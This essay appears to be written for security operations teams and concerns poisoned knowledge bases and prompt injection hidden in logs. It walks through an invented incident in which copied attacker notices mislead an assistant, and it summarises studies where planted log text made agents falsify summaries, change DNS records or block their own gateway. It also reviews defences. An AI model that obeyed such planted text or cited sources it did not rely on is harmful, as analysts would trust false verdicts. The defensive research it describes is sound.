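The threat report is genuine and describes a criminal group whose malware contacts its control servers every 60 seconds. It lists the address ranges where the group rents those servers, and the address behind vaultsync.example, which appears in the alert, falls within one of those ranges. But the report dates from before the attackers registered the domain, so it does not mention the name the analyst typed, and it scores lower than the three copies that do.

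The copies also kept part of the report from reaching the model. The knowledge base stores the report's description of the group and its list of addresses as separate passages. The description ranked fourth in the search and reached the model, but the list, which connects the group to this domain, ranked sixth and did not. If the search had counted the three copies as one, the list would have ranked fourth and reached the model too.

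That might not have been enough, given how often a single CorruptRAG text succeeded against several genuine passages. The notice names the domain, gives it an owner and explains the 60-second interval. The model could use the threat report to reach the opposite conclusion only by matching an address to a range and then deciding that a two-year-old pattern still applies.

The asset record lists the server's owner and a nightly backup but doesn't name the backup product, so it can't confirm that the traffic comes from backup software. A model that has just read three descriptions of backup software could easily treat the record as support for them, though a careful reader might doubt that a nightly backup would need to contact a remote server every minute.

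The assistant does not use the similarity scores after the search has chosen the passages, and nothing in the passages shows that three of them come from one page. The assistant answers that the domain is benign and that the connections are routine check-ins by backup software. It cites the support page, the feed and the community entry, which look to the analyst like three separate sources.

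## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

An attacker who wants to plant a false report has to publish it and hope that a search returns it. Logs are easier to write to, because anyone who connects to one of the organisation's systems leaves text in them. That text can contain false claims, as a report can, but most research on logs concerns indirect prompt injection.

### What an attacker writes by connecting

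When someone requests a web page, the server logs the time, the visitor's IP address, the page's address and the browser's name. The time comes from the server's clock, and the IP address is hard to fake because the reply has to reach it. The visitor's software sends the page address and browser name, and it can put almost any text in either. A failed login also leaves the attempted username in a log, and a domain lookup leaves the domain name.

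Forged log entries are an old problem. *Log Injection*, a wiki page by the software-security foundation OWASP that was last revised in 2019, warned that attackers could forge entries if applications logged users' input without checking it. Language models add a further risk. A model reading the log may obey instructions hidden in it, because it receives log entries and the operator's instructions as one sequence of text.

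Tom Neaves of SpiderLabs, the research team at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrated the attack on three kinds of log. In the first two examples in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, he hid instructions in a web request and in the username of a failed remote login. Both times, the model followed the instructions and gave a false source address in its summary.

The third example used Windows, which logs the username and domain of each failed login. Neaves found documentation that limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in each field, enough for an instruction. The model's summary then replaced the real computer name and address with those of a payroll machine, without mentioning the change. An analyst who believed the summary might investigate the payroll machine while the attack continued elsewhere.

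Neaves told Microsoft about the field lengths before he published this example. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* (January 2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre decided the issue, which concerned how Windows records failed logins, did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. Neaves did not name the model that wrote the summary, so the example is not evidence about any Microsoft assistant. He also showed only one response to each planted instruction, which shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

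Google did fix a comparable flaw in its own assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, according to *The Trifecta* by the security firm Tenable. Tenable found that text in a request could enter an organisation's logs and then influence the assistant when a user asked it to explain those logs.

### Three tests and why their figures differ

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added an instruction to every malicious one. The model, gpt-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers compared four techniques:

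- A direct override orders the model to disregard its instructions.
- A persona hijack claims to speak for someone with authority, such as a SOC administrator.
- Context manipulation imitates the layout around the log, so that the entry appears to have ended and a verdict to follow.
- An obfuscated payload makes the instruction look like encoded data.

Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled benign, and obfuscated payloads failed at every task. Without defences, persona hijacks got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign, and context manipulation succeeded in 96% of summaries. Across all techniques and tasks, the average success rate was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. But an attacker would soon drop the techniques that fail, and the averages for persona hijacks and context manipulation alone are 50.5% and 23.5%.

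Other evidence suggests that models have become better at refusing crude commands. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of AI malware analysis, cites a real malware sample from 2025 containing a direct override, which the model recognised and refused. The study reports that a plausible story about why a file is harmless can still mislead the model.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, LogInject, in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. It covers four possible attacker aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud systems and can run commands to fix them. Shah's test system intercepted every command, so none ran.

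| Test | Design | Models | Task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | 48 combinations of technique, defence and task, each with 120 malicious logs | gpt-4o-mini | Label a log, summarise it or recommend a response | 0% to 96%; average 26.6% undefended, 11.8% with the strongest defence |
| Karanjai and colleagues | 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial | Three production models | Analyse security logs | Up to 88.2%, average 83.4%; 8.4% remained after layered defences |
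| Shah | 32 planted instructions and 10 harmless controls, five runs each | Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Investigate and fix a fault, with commands available | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

These percentages measure different things. Pandey and Bhujang count a summary that leaves out the attack as a success for the attacker. Shah counts a run as a success only if the first dangerous command exactly matches the planted one. Counting any dangerous command raises the rate from 0% to 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 53.8% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this looser count can include commands that the planted instructions didn't cause, since Claude Opus 4.6 attempted a dangerous command in 15.6% of runs with planted instructions and in 18% of runs without any.

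The amount of other text in the search also affects whether a model follows a planted instruction. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small models on local hardware, a set-up close to that of many private assistants. In 16.1% of 2,250 runs, the models followed a planted instruction to refer readers to the attacker's email address. With only ten logs, one of them poisoned, they followed it in 60.4% of runs. With 50 logs, the models received the poisoned entry every time but never followed it, and with 100 the search did not return it. A SOC still can't rely on volume for protection, because an analyst investigating one alert often narrows the search to a handful of entries.

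Results also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed in 92% of undefended labelling tests, but the success rate against the real model was 0%. An average of the three tests would mix old and new models, different tasks and different definitions of success, so it would not describe any system a SOC might run.

### Why summaries are more exposed than labels

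Planted text can influence a model in more ways when the model summarises a log entry than when it picks a one-word label from a short list. The text can affect which details the summary treats as important, which it leaves out and how certain it sounds.

Pandey and Bhujang found that context manipulation succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, but they counted none that explicitly labelled the attack benign. The summaries mostly omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The count may be slightly off, because one example they print calls the traffic benign. A monitoring tool that checks only for benign verdicts would still miss most of these failures.

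The researchers tried three defences. Structured prompting puts each log field between tags and tells the model the contents are untrusted. Sanitising adds a filter that replaces typical injection wording. Constrained output uses the structured prompt without the filter and limits the answer to a fixed label or a ready-made sentence. The table shows success rates for the two techniques that worked.

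| Defence | Labels: persona hijack | Labels: context manipulation | Summaries: persona hijack | Summaries: context manipulation | Recommendations: persona hijack | Recommendations: context manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured prompting | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Sanitising | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

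Summaries were not always worse than labels, since persona hijacks changed more labels than summaries when there were no defences. Sanitising did about as well as constrained output against these two techniques (22.5% against 23.5%), so constrained output looks less impressive here than in the overall average. A fixed list of answers limits what the model can write, but the model still reads the planted text before it chooses. The test did not combine sanitising with constrained output, which seems an obvious thing to try.

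Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, found a larger benefit from a fixed format. The agents collected forensic evidence from a computer where a scheduled task contained an instruction to report no threat. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded in 0–12% of runs when the prompt specified a record in a fixed data format, and in 34–100% when it specified a brief review. The fixed-format prompt also divided the investigation into steps, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

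### When the assistant can act

A misleading summary does harm only if an analyst believes it, but an assistant that can run commands, change settings or isolate machines can do damage before anyone reads its explanation.

In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models tickets, alerts and logs from network operations and had each choose one tool to use. Planted text led to an unsafe choice in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. The rate was 67.5% for blunt commands and 97.5% for more plausible text, such as a fake approval or a claimed emergency. Warnings in the prompt reduced the overall rate to between 18% and 26%, depending on their wording and layout.

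An ordinary program that checked each proposed change against the organisation's approval records stopped every unsafe action. The benchmark's design helped, because it assumes that attackers can't alter those records, and none of the fake approvals appeared in them. Blocking all configuration changes was nearly as safe, with 5% unsafe actions, but it also stopped every legitimate change.

Nguyen tested the full attack on a deployed system in which a model read the logs and sent its decisions straight to a firewall. Planted log text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, so an attacker could cause an outage without access to the SOC. Eight scenarios on one system are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds, but they show that it can work outside a simulation.

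SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a related attack that researchers from the security firm Tenet presented at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. The researchers sent a website a request with planted text in the browser name. Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged the request, and a coding agent that reviewed the log then changed the site's DNS records, which control where its visitors and email go.

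In Shah's main test, Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, but Tenet reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code running the same model. The product, the task and the planted text all differed, so a model with a zero rate in one test may still be vulnerable in another use.

One agent can also pass the instruction to another. Sentry's own AI agent read a fake error report and included the attacker's suggested fix in its analysis for the error-tracking service. A second agent relied on that analysis and ran the attacker's software. A SOC whose assistant reads another product's AI summaries could face the same problem, because the summary no longer shows that an outsider wrote the advice.

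Telling a model not to act helps, but not reliably. When Shah's prompt said to report findings without executing any fixes, most models stopped or almost stopped trying to run the planted command, but Llama 3.3 70B still tried in 30% of runs. Removing the tool that runs commands is safer, but an attacker can still distort the model's answer. Nakajima notes that restricted permissions prevent an attacker from taking over the forensic tool's functions, but not from hiding evidence or creating false leads.

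### Defences for log text

Commercial prompt-injection filters did poorly on logs. Of Shah's 32 planted instructions, Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, while Amazon's did not inspect text returned by tools. All the filters that scanned such text detected the same instructions when the surrounding log format was removed. Shah argues that they missed instructions in logs because timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like routine operational advice.

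Filters that examine one entry at a time have a further weakness. Karanjai and colleagues split instructions across several log entries, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Their layered defences, which combined filtering, a stricter prompt and checks on the output, left 8.4% of attacks working. That may be too many when an attempt costs one web request. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be:

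1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one text will probably stop similar ones, but an attacker can vary the wording.

Relying on the model to spot injections is not enough either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 115 of Shah's 160 runs but attempted a dangerous command of its own in 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and tried to run the rest.

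A more dependable defence is to have ordinary software copy important facts from the log, so that the model never rewrites them. In Neaves's Windows example, the true source address was in a separate field that his planted text did not alter. If the assistant's screen had shown that field beside the summary, the analyst could have seen that the two disagreed. Nguyen applied the same idea to actions, requiring every address or other detail in a privileged action to come from a trusted field. With this rule in place, none of the eight scenarios led to a harmful action. The assistant's conclusion can still be wrong, because an attacker who connects from a hijacked computer leaves that computer's real address in the log.

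In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington (2026) labels each log field with its provenance (where the text came from) and rejects high-impact actions based on untrusted fields such as browser names. Eight of ten injections succeeded without this check, and none succeeded with it. The eight successes are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where an agent with no safeguards took harmful actions in only 22% of a group of tests that included such injections. The principle is more convincing than the numbers because all the cases were artificial.

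Sanitising should change only the copy that the model reads, because investigators may need the original. A sentence addressed to an AI analyst is itself evidence, since ordinary browsers don't send one. A SOC can raise an alert when it finds such text, though a short claim of authority may be hard to tell apart from normal log content.

The fields that need this protection vary between organisations, because collection software may shorten, rename or drop text before it reaches the assistant. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes a project at Salesforce to catalogue which attacker-controlled fields survive in a production SIEM and whether text in them influences the agents that read it. A smaller team can begin by sending a harmless, unique phrase through each public-facing field and searching for it in the model's input.

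## Filtering sources before the assistant uses them

A SOC can filter reports, feeds and notes at several points between their arrival and the assistant's answer. Most research concerns the later points. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works and counted 42 on attacks that begin by poisoning the knowledge base, but only four on defences that mainly protect it.

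### Checking documents as they arrive

RAG-H, the hardened design that Ceraku proposes, starts by checking documents as they enter. If a document has a digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, the system verifies the signature. It then checks that required fields are present, that dates and indicators have a valid format, and that the text contains no instructions to a model. It also looks up the source's reputation. The system combines the results into a trust score, though the paper doesn't explain how much each check counts. It rejects documents with low scores, admits those with middling scores under a low-confidence label, and admits the rest normally.

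Format checks mainly catch careless attackers. A signature proves who issued a report, but the report may still be wrong. In the VirusTotal episode, vendors drew the wrong conclusion from files that somebody else had altered, so their reports would have been wrong even with a valid signature. Many blogs and open feeds don't sign anything, so a SOC that insisted on signatures would lose much of its intelligence.

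Recording the source of each document's copied text may be more useful. In the invented incident, storing the support page's address with each of the three copies would have let the search count them as one source, leaving room for the list of address ranges.

Quarantine is a stricter option that keeps documents from unknown sources out of the search until someone reviews them or a waiting period ends. A waiting period of a few days would not have helped here, because the attackers published their notice weeks before the alert.

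### Scoring documents by their support

Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is on the right subject, so it usually doesn't filter out planted passages, which tend to be on topic. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add a credibility score for threat intelligence. They first released the method as RAGRank, named after PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages by the links they receive. A document scores well when other documents support it, and support from a high-scoring document counts for more.

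Threat reports rarely link to each other, so Jia and colleagues had a language model infer the links. It compares two documents and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the earlier one's discussion. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. The score of a document d is then:

score(d) = (1 − 0.85) / n + 0.85 × Σ [score(j) × share(j, d)]

Here n is the number of documents, the sum runs over every document j that links to d, and share(j, d) is the fraction of j's total link weight that goes to d.

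Suppose a knowledge base holds four documents. A is a government advisory. B is a vendor report that builds on A. C is a new report by an independent researcher that builds equally on A and B. D is a planted notice with no links to or from the others.

| Document | Links from | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, advisory | B and C | 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0534 + 0.0375 / 2) | 0.0989 |
| B, vendor report | C | 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 / 2) | 0.0534 |
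| C, new report | None | 0.15 / 4 | 0.0375 |
| D, planted notice | None | 0.15 / 4 | 0.0375 |

The planted notice scores well below the advisory, as intended. But the genuine new report gets the same score as the notice, because nobody has had time to build on it.

AuthRank corrects for this in two ways. Once a document passes a chosen age, its score falls by one percentage point a month. AuthRank also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents. If C's author also wrote A, C's total becomes 0.0375 + 0.0989 = 0.1364, the highest of the four. This second correction doesn't help researchers with no earlier work in the knowledge base, and an attacker can get the full increase by convincingly using the name of A's author. Finally, AuthRank rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

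The same arithmetic can help the attacker. If the false notice takes A's place in the invented incident, the feed's copy takes B's, the community entry takes C's and the genuine threat report takes D's, the notice scores 0.0989 and the threat report 0.0375. A real knowledge base would probably contain other documents that support the threat report, but the copies would still raise the notice's score. This is another reason to merge copies before counting support. Jia and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the scoring, and they leave attacks that manufacture support to later work.

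When an analyst asks a question, AuthRank first retrieves the passages most similar to the question, fetching twice as many as it needs. It then re-ranks them by credibility and keeps the top half. Searching by similarity first keeps out reports that are famous but irrelevant.

On MS-MARCO questions with one to five poisoned documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The researchers also built a small threat-intelligence collection of about 300 excerpts and asked five questions about known attacker groups, with ten poisoned excerpts aimed at each question. The model answered four correctly, and for those four the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, while the best poisoned excerpt scored between 0.25 and 0.33. For the fifth, the search returned only poisoned excerpts and the model declined to answer. These results are encouraging, but the model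 may well have known some answers from training, such as whether Cozy Bear is Russian or Chinese.

In *ClaimTrust*, Qian, Li and Wang (2025) use a similar graph that links documents by comparing their claims. They report gains in accuracy, but Jia and colleagues see two weaknesses. A false claim can earn a high score if it appears among many true ones in the same document. ClaimTrust also lets links count against a document, so an attacker could plant contradictions to lower a genuine report's ranking.

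### Using analysts' feedback

Links show which documents agree, but false documents can also agree with each other, so some systems start from human judgements. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a method that starts with documents people have marked as reliable or unreliable and spreads those marks through a graph. It moves the scores of documents that support each other closer together and the scores of those that contradict each other further apart.

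When 30% of documents were marked, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the question set and search method. Answers improved even with newer models such as GPT-5, whose accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 43% to 62%.

The test was easier than a SOC's work because, for two of the three question sets, Li and Chen invented the sources and never mixed true and false documents within one. A real source, such as a community platform, can carry both good reports and a planted one. On the two sets with invented sources, removing the source links lowered the factual share from 92% to 79%, still well above the 51% without any scoring.

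They also simulated the feedback. Accuracy still improved when 40% of the marks were wrong, but those errors were random. A convincing false report could mislead many analysts in the same direction, and their approval would raise the score of everything that agrees with the report. A SOC should probably take feedback only from closed investigations in which someone confirmed the facts independently, not from an analyst's first impression of an answer.

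### Removing near-copies and using the model's memory

An attacker who plants several texts for one question often produces texts that resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance in the first of its two stages. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and discards a group whose members are suspiciously alike. A check on overlapping wording stops it from discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

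This stage might have removed all three copies of the false notice in the invented incident. But genuine warnings also spread by copying, so if ten feeds repeat a government advisory, the filter could remove the advisory too. Merging near-copies into one passage avoids that loss.

In the second stage, the model writes what it can about the question without using the retrieved passages, compares this with the passages that remain and chooses the more reliable source. When the attacker planted only one text, this stage accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. With Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 68% of HotpotQA questions without a defence, 54% with the first stage alone and 13% with both.

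The same model answered 57% of those questions correctly without any documents, so it could often check the false passage against a correct answer from its training. It would have no such answer for a domain registered last week, and TrustRAG's stronger stage would have little to check the retrieved passages against.

### Removing instructions

Before passages reach the model, RAG-H scans them line by line and deletes lines that match fixed patterns, such as phrases telling a model to ignore earlier orders, but keeps the rest of the document. Because the filter is an ordinary program, instructions in planted text can't make it keep a matching line.

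Ceraku derived some of the patterns from the poisoned documents in her own collection, so the filter may work less well on documents worded differently. Some patterns are broad. Repeated exclamation marks count as suspicious, and the filter would remove a real prompt injection quoted in a threat report. As with logs, the SOC should keep the original. The filter does not remove false claims written as plain fact.

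### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits the damage from poisoned passages that get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage and outputs "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers. Because each answer is based on a single passage, one planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

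If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls at most one. Of the nine genuine passages, six lead to "malicious", two to "benign" and one to "I don't know". "Malicious" leads by four votes, so one planted vote can't change the result. If the genuine votes were four to three, a planted vote could produce a tie, and the guarantee would fail.

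For short free-text answers, the system counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the frequent keywords and has the model write a final answer from those alone. In the paper's main setting, a keyword must appear in at least three answers or 20% of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so a word from a single planted passage is removed, but with five answers the threshold falls to one and the word is kept. A second method, better suited to longer answers, combines the model's predictions for each next word.

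Xiang and colleagues can prove, for some questions, that the answer will be correct whatever the attacker writes. With one poisoned passage in ten, they proved this for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, using two older 7-billion-parameter models. The proof requires a known limit on the number of poisoned passages retrieved, and it can succeed only if useful genuine passages outnumber the poisoned ones. With five poisoned passages in ten, they could not prove any answer correct.

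The invented incident does not meet that condition, because three of the five passages come from the attackers' notice and neither of the other two names the domain. RobustRAG would count three votes for "benign" and none against. Answering from each passage separately could even hide the truth, because the assistant must combine the description of the criminal group with its list of addresses to make the case against the domain. The researchers say they studied only questions that a single passage can answer. Putting several passages in each group helps the assistant combine evidence, but leaves fewer groups to outvote a poisoned one.

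Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared both defences in their 2025 benchmark, using GPT-4o mini and Natural Questions. In the last two rows, the attacker plants an instruction to refuse, so the attack succeeds when the model declines to answer.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Attack success | 62% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | Correct answers | 27% | 43% | 68% |
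| CorruptRAG, fluent variant | Attack success | 88% | 26% | 4% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent variant | Correct answers | 4% | 46% | 70% |
| Instruction to refuse | Attack success | 85% | 53% | 1% |
| Instruction to refuse | Correct answers | 15% | 42% | 75% |

TrustRAG looks much better here, but these are general-knowledge questions, where a model's memory is most useful. A SOC would need to repeat the comparison with questions about recent threats before choosing between the methods.

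### Letting the assistant decline

When the remaining evidence is weak, an assistant can refuse to give a verdict. In a test by Jia and colleagues that closely resembles the invented incident, an attacker publishes a blog post saying that a domain is harmless before using it in an attack. The assistant called the domain benign without AuthRank. When AuthRank was used, the post's credibility score was only 0.05, an unrelated genuine document moved to the top, and the assistant answered that it didn't know.

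That answer is much safer, although AuthRank did not detect the lie and would have treated a true post from an unknown blog the same way. The analyst still has to investigate, and needs to see that "I don't know" means missing evidence, not a clean result. When the assistant refuses to answer, it should therefore list what it found and explain why that wasn't enough.

An attacker can exploit refusals too. In the table, a planted instruction made the undefended system refuse 85% of the time. If an attacker can do this for questions about the attacker's own servers, analysts lose the assistant's help when they need it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a system could avoid every attack by refusing every question, so a test has to report correct answers as well as attacks prevented.

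### RAG-H's results

RAG-H combines most of these controls and also blocks automated action when trust is low. Ceraku tested it on 300 threat-intelligence documents, 90 of them poisoned with misleading claims or hidden instructions. A program generated 100 questions that an analyst might ask. For each question, the system retrieved five passages and GPT-4o mini answered.

The median share of poisoned passages was about 0.6 without defences and about 0.4 with RAG-H. Picking documents at random would give an average share of 0.3, since 90 of the 300 documents were poisoned. The undefended search therefore returned poisoned passages about twice as often as chance, presumably because the planted texts closely matched the questions. RAG-H removed much of that excess but still did slightly worse than chance. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against an average, and the median for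 random picks would be lower, at 0.2.

Two poisoned passages could still change the answer, since a single CorruptRAG text often did so in other tests. The entry checks should have rejected or labelled poisoned documents before any search. Either many of these documents passed the checks, or the test didn't apply the checks to them. The paper doesn't separate the effect of each layer, so readers can't tell which.

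RAG-H gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system on clean documents, and its accuracy dropped more sharply on poisoned documents. Ceraku attributes this to refusals, which the test counted as errors. That is plausible, and a refusal is often better than a wrong verdict, but because the test counted both as errors, its accuracy measure can't show how many false answers RAG-H prevented. Refusals also explain why RAG-H was faster overall, since a short refusal takes less time to write than a full answer.

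Ceraku concludes that layered controls produced the largest reduction in the "Poison Impact Rate", the paper's main measure of harm. The paper gives no value for that rate, with or without the defences, and no test that adds the layers one at a time. The only measured reduction in poisoning is the fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Ceraku also simulated the analyst feedback, and leaves to future work any trials with working analysts and with attackers who adapt to the defence. RAG-H is a sensible list of controls, but the evidence for how well they work together is weak so far.

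### When the true report is the only one

The first report of a new attack has no corroboration. It may come from an unknown researcher, contradict older reports about a product, and describe an indicator that no other source lists. A strict filter could hide it during the hours when a SOC most needs it.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the property that suppresses planted documents also suppresses genuine first reports. Neither their test nor any of the others here measured how often this happens. A SOC could measure it by taking old reports that later proved correct, restoring the knowledge base to the day each one appeared, and checking whether the assistant would have shown it.

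The best way to handle an uncorroborated report is to label it and keep it. RAG-H's middle category does this when a report enters the system, but the label is useless if a later step drops the passage. AuthRank discards half of the passages it fetches, and a new report with a low score is likely to be among them. A SOC could reserve one place among the retained passages for the most relevant recent report, whatever its score, and show it to the analyst as new and unconfirmed.

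Some evidence suggests that models use such labels. In one of Li and Chen's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 28% of questions correctly with no defence. Showing it each document's trust score, without removing any documents, raised this to 35%. Re-ranking the documents without showing the scores gave 41%, and doing both gave 46%. Labels alone kept every document in view but gave less protection than re-ranking or the two combined.

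The SOC can reduce that drawback by treating warnings and reassurances differently. An unconfirmed report that a domain is dangerous justifies a quick search of the logs, which takes little time even if the report is false, but an unconfirmed report that a domain is safe should not close an alert. This rule would have protected the analyst in the invented incident without hiding a genuine first warning. An attacker could still waste analysts' time with false warnings, so an unconfirmed warning should not be enough to shut down a server.

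Labels also have to change as evidence arrives. AuthRank calculates its scores in advance, and building the links for the first time can take a few hours. Unless the SOC updates the scores often, a report that three vendors confirmed this morning may still have last night's low score.

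## Checking an answer against its cited sources

Some planted documents will get past any filter, so an analyst also needs a way to test the answer itself. The usual aid is citations, where the assistant follows a sentence with a numbered link to a document that supposedly supports it. In the invented incident, the assistant called vaultsync.example benign and cited three pages, all of which repeat a notice that the attackers published.

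Citations help even in a case like this. They give the analyst a claim to test (that the domain belongs to a backup vendor) and a source to judge, rather than only a verdict. They also lead back to the poisoned document, which the SOC will have to find if the answer proves wrong.

A citation can't show that its source is true. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the model accurately repeats a false document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats the same warning from the researchers who trained GopherCite, a 2022 model that quotes its sources: "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

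An analyst can check a cited answer by asking six questions in order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the passage support the claim?
3. Did the answer depend on that passage?
4. Who wrote it, and when?
5. Do several citations share one origin?
6. Does evidence that the attacker could not write agree?

Questions 1 to 3 cover mistakes the assistant made with its sources, and questions 4 to 6 cover problems in the sources themselves. A successful poisoning attack may cause none of the mistakes covered by the first three, so an analyst who stops there could accept a false answer.

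### Does the source exist and support the claim?

Models that answer without searching sometimes invent a title or a link, which Wallat and colleagues consider relatively easy to spot. A private assistant can prevent most of this by using an ordinary program to check that each citation matches a document the search returned. Web pages are harder to check because they can change or vanish after the assistant reads them, and an attacker has good reason to delete a false notice once it has worked. The assistant should therefore save the text it read and link to that copy. The US Intelligence Community's 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year.

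A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which only 51.5% of statements were fully supported, and a study in which up to 90% of medical answers were not fully supported. In ALCE, a 2023 test of cited answers, even the best models' answers lacked complete support half the time on one set of questions. Current models may do better, but these results are reason enough to read the cited passage.

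Partial support is probably the more common problem in a SOC. In the SteamCleanup case, a citation to the scan results would have been real and relevant, but detections by 17 of 95 scanners don't support the report's use of "confirmed".

The most important claim in an answer may also have no citation. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The model attached five citations to the novel and its title but none to "three months", the only fact the question asked for. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models begin with an unsupported yes or no and cite documents a sentence or two later. An analyst should first look for a citation that supports the verdict.

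### Did the answer depend on the source?

A model can take a claim from its training or from another passage, then cite whichever page seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

The difference matters most after a mistake. If the assistant took a false claim from one page and cited another, the SOC may remove a harmless document and leave the poisoned one in place.

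To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously ignored.

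The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* repeats that description. The experiment measured only how often a planted phrase attracted a citation from one model, so it doesn't show that 57% of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more careful version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article was still among the passages it was given.

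The citation moved this way for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web documents. The paper gives a pooled rate of 10.7%, but its counts for this model come to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%. These figures are lower than 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whereas Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared. The models and the planted phrases also differed.

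Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had made by further training the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited clearly more faithfully than the original model, and the test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. A SOC therefore can't assume that an assistant that answers accurately also cites accurately.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to support it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since the pages weren't used to produce the answer. In the 2025 survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, such methods made up 18% of the approaches that draw on outside sources. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during and after writing, and found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many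 citations are correct. A later search can still be useful as a second look, but the screen should label its results as found afterwards, because they can't show where the claim came from.

One way to test whether an answer depends on a source is to remove the source and ask the question again. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that does this for each retrieved document and records whether the answer or its citations change. The system scores these changes separately from whether the answer is correct and whether its citations match the documents known to support it.

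Removing one document at a time would mislead the analyst in the invented incident. Without the support page, the assistant still has the feed's copy and the community entry, so it probably still answers "benign". The same happens if the analyst removes either of the others instead. Each page therefore seems to have no influence, although together they produced the answer. The test works only if the analyst removes all the copies at once.

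*ProvenAI* also shows why software should match documents by a unique identifier and not by title. It compares titles with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words in both titles / distinct words across the two titles

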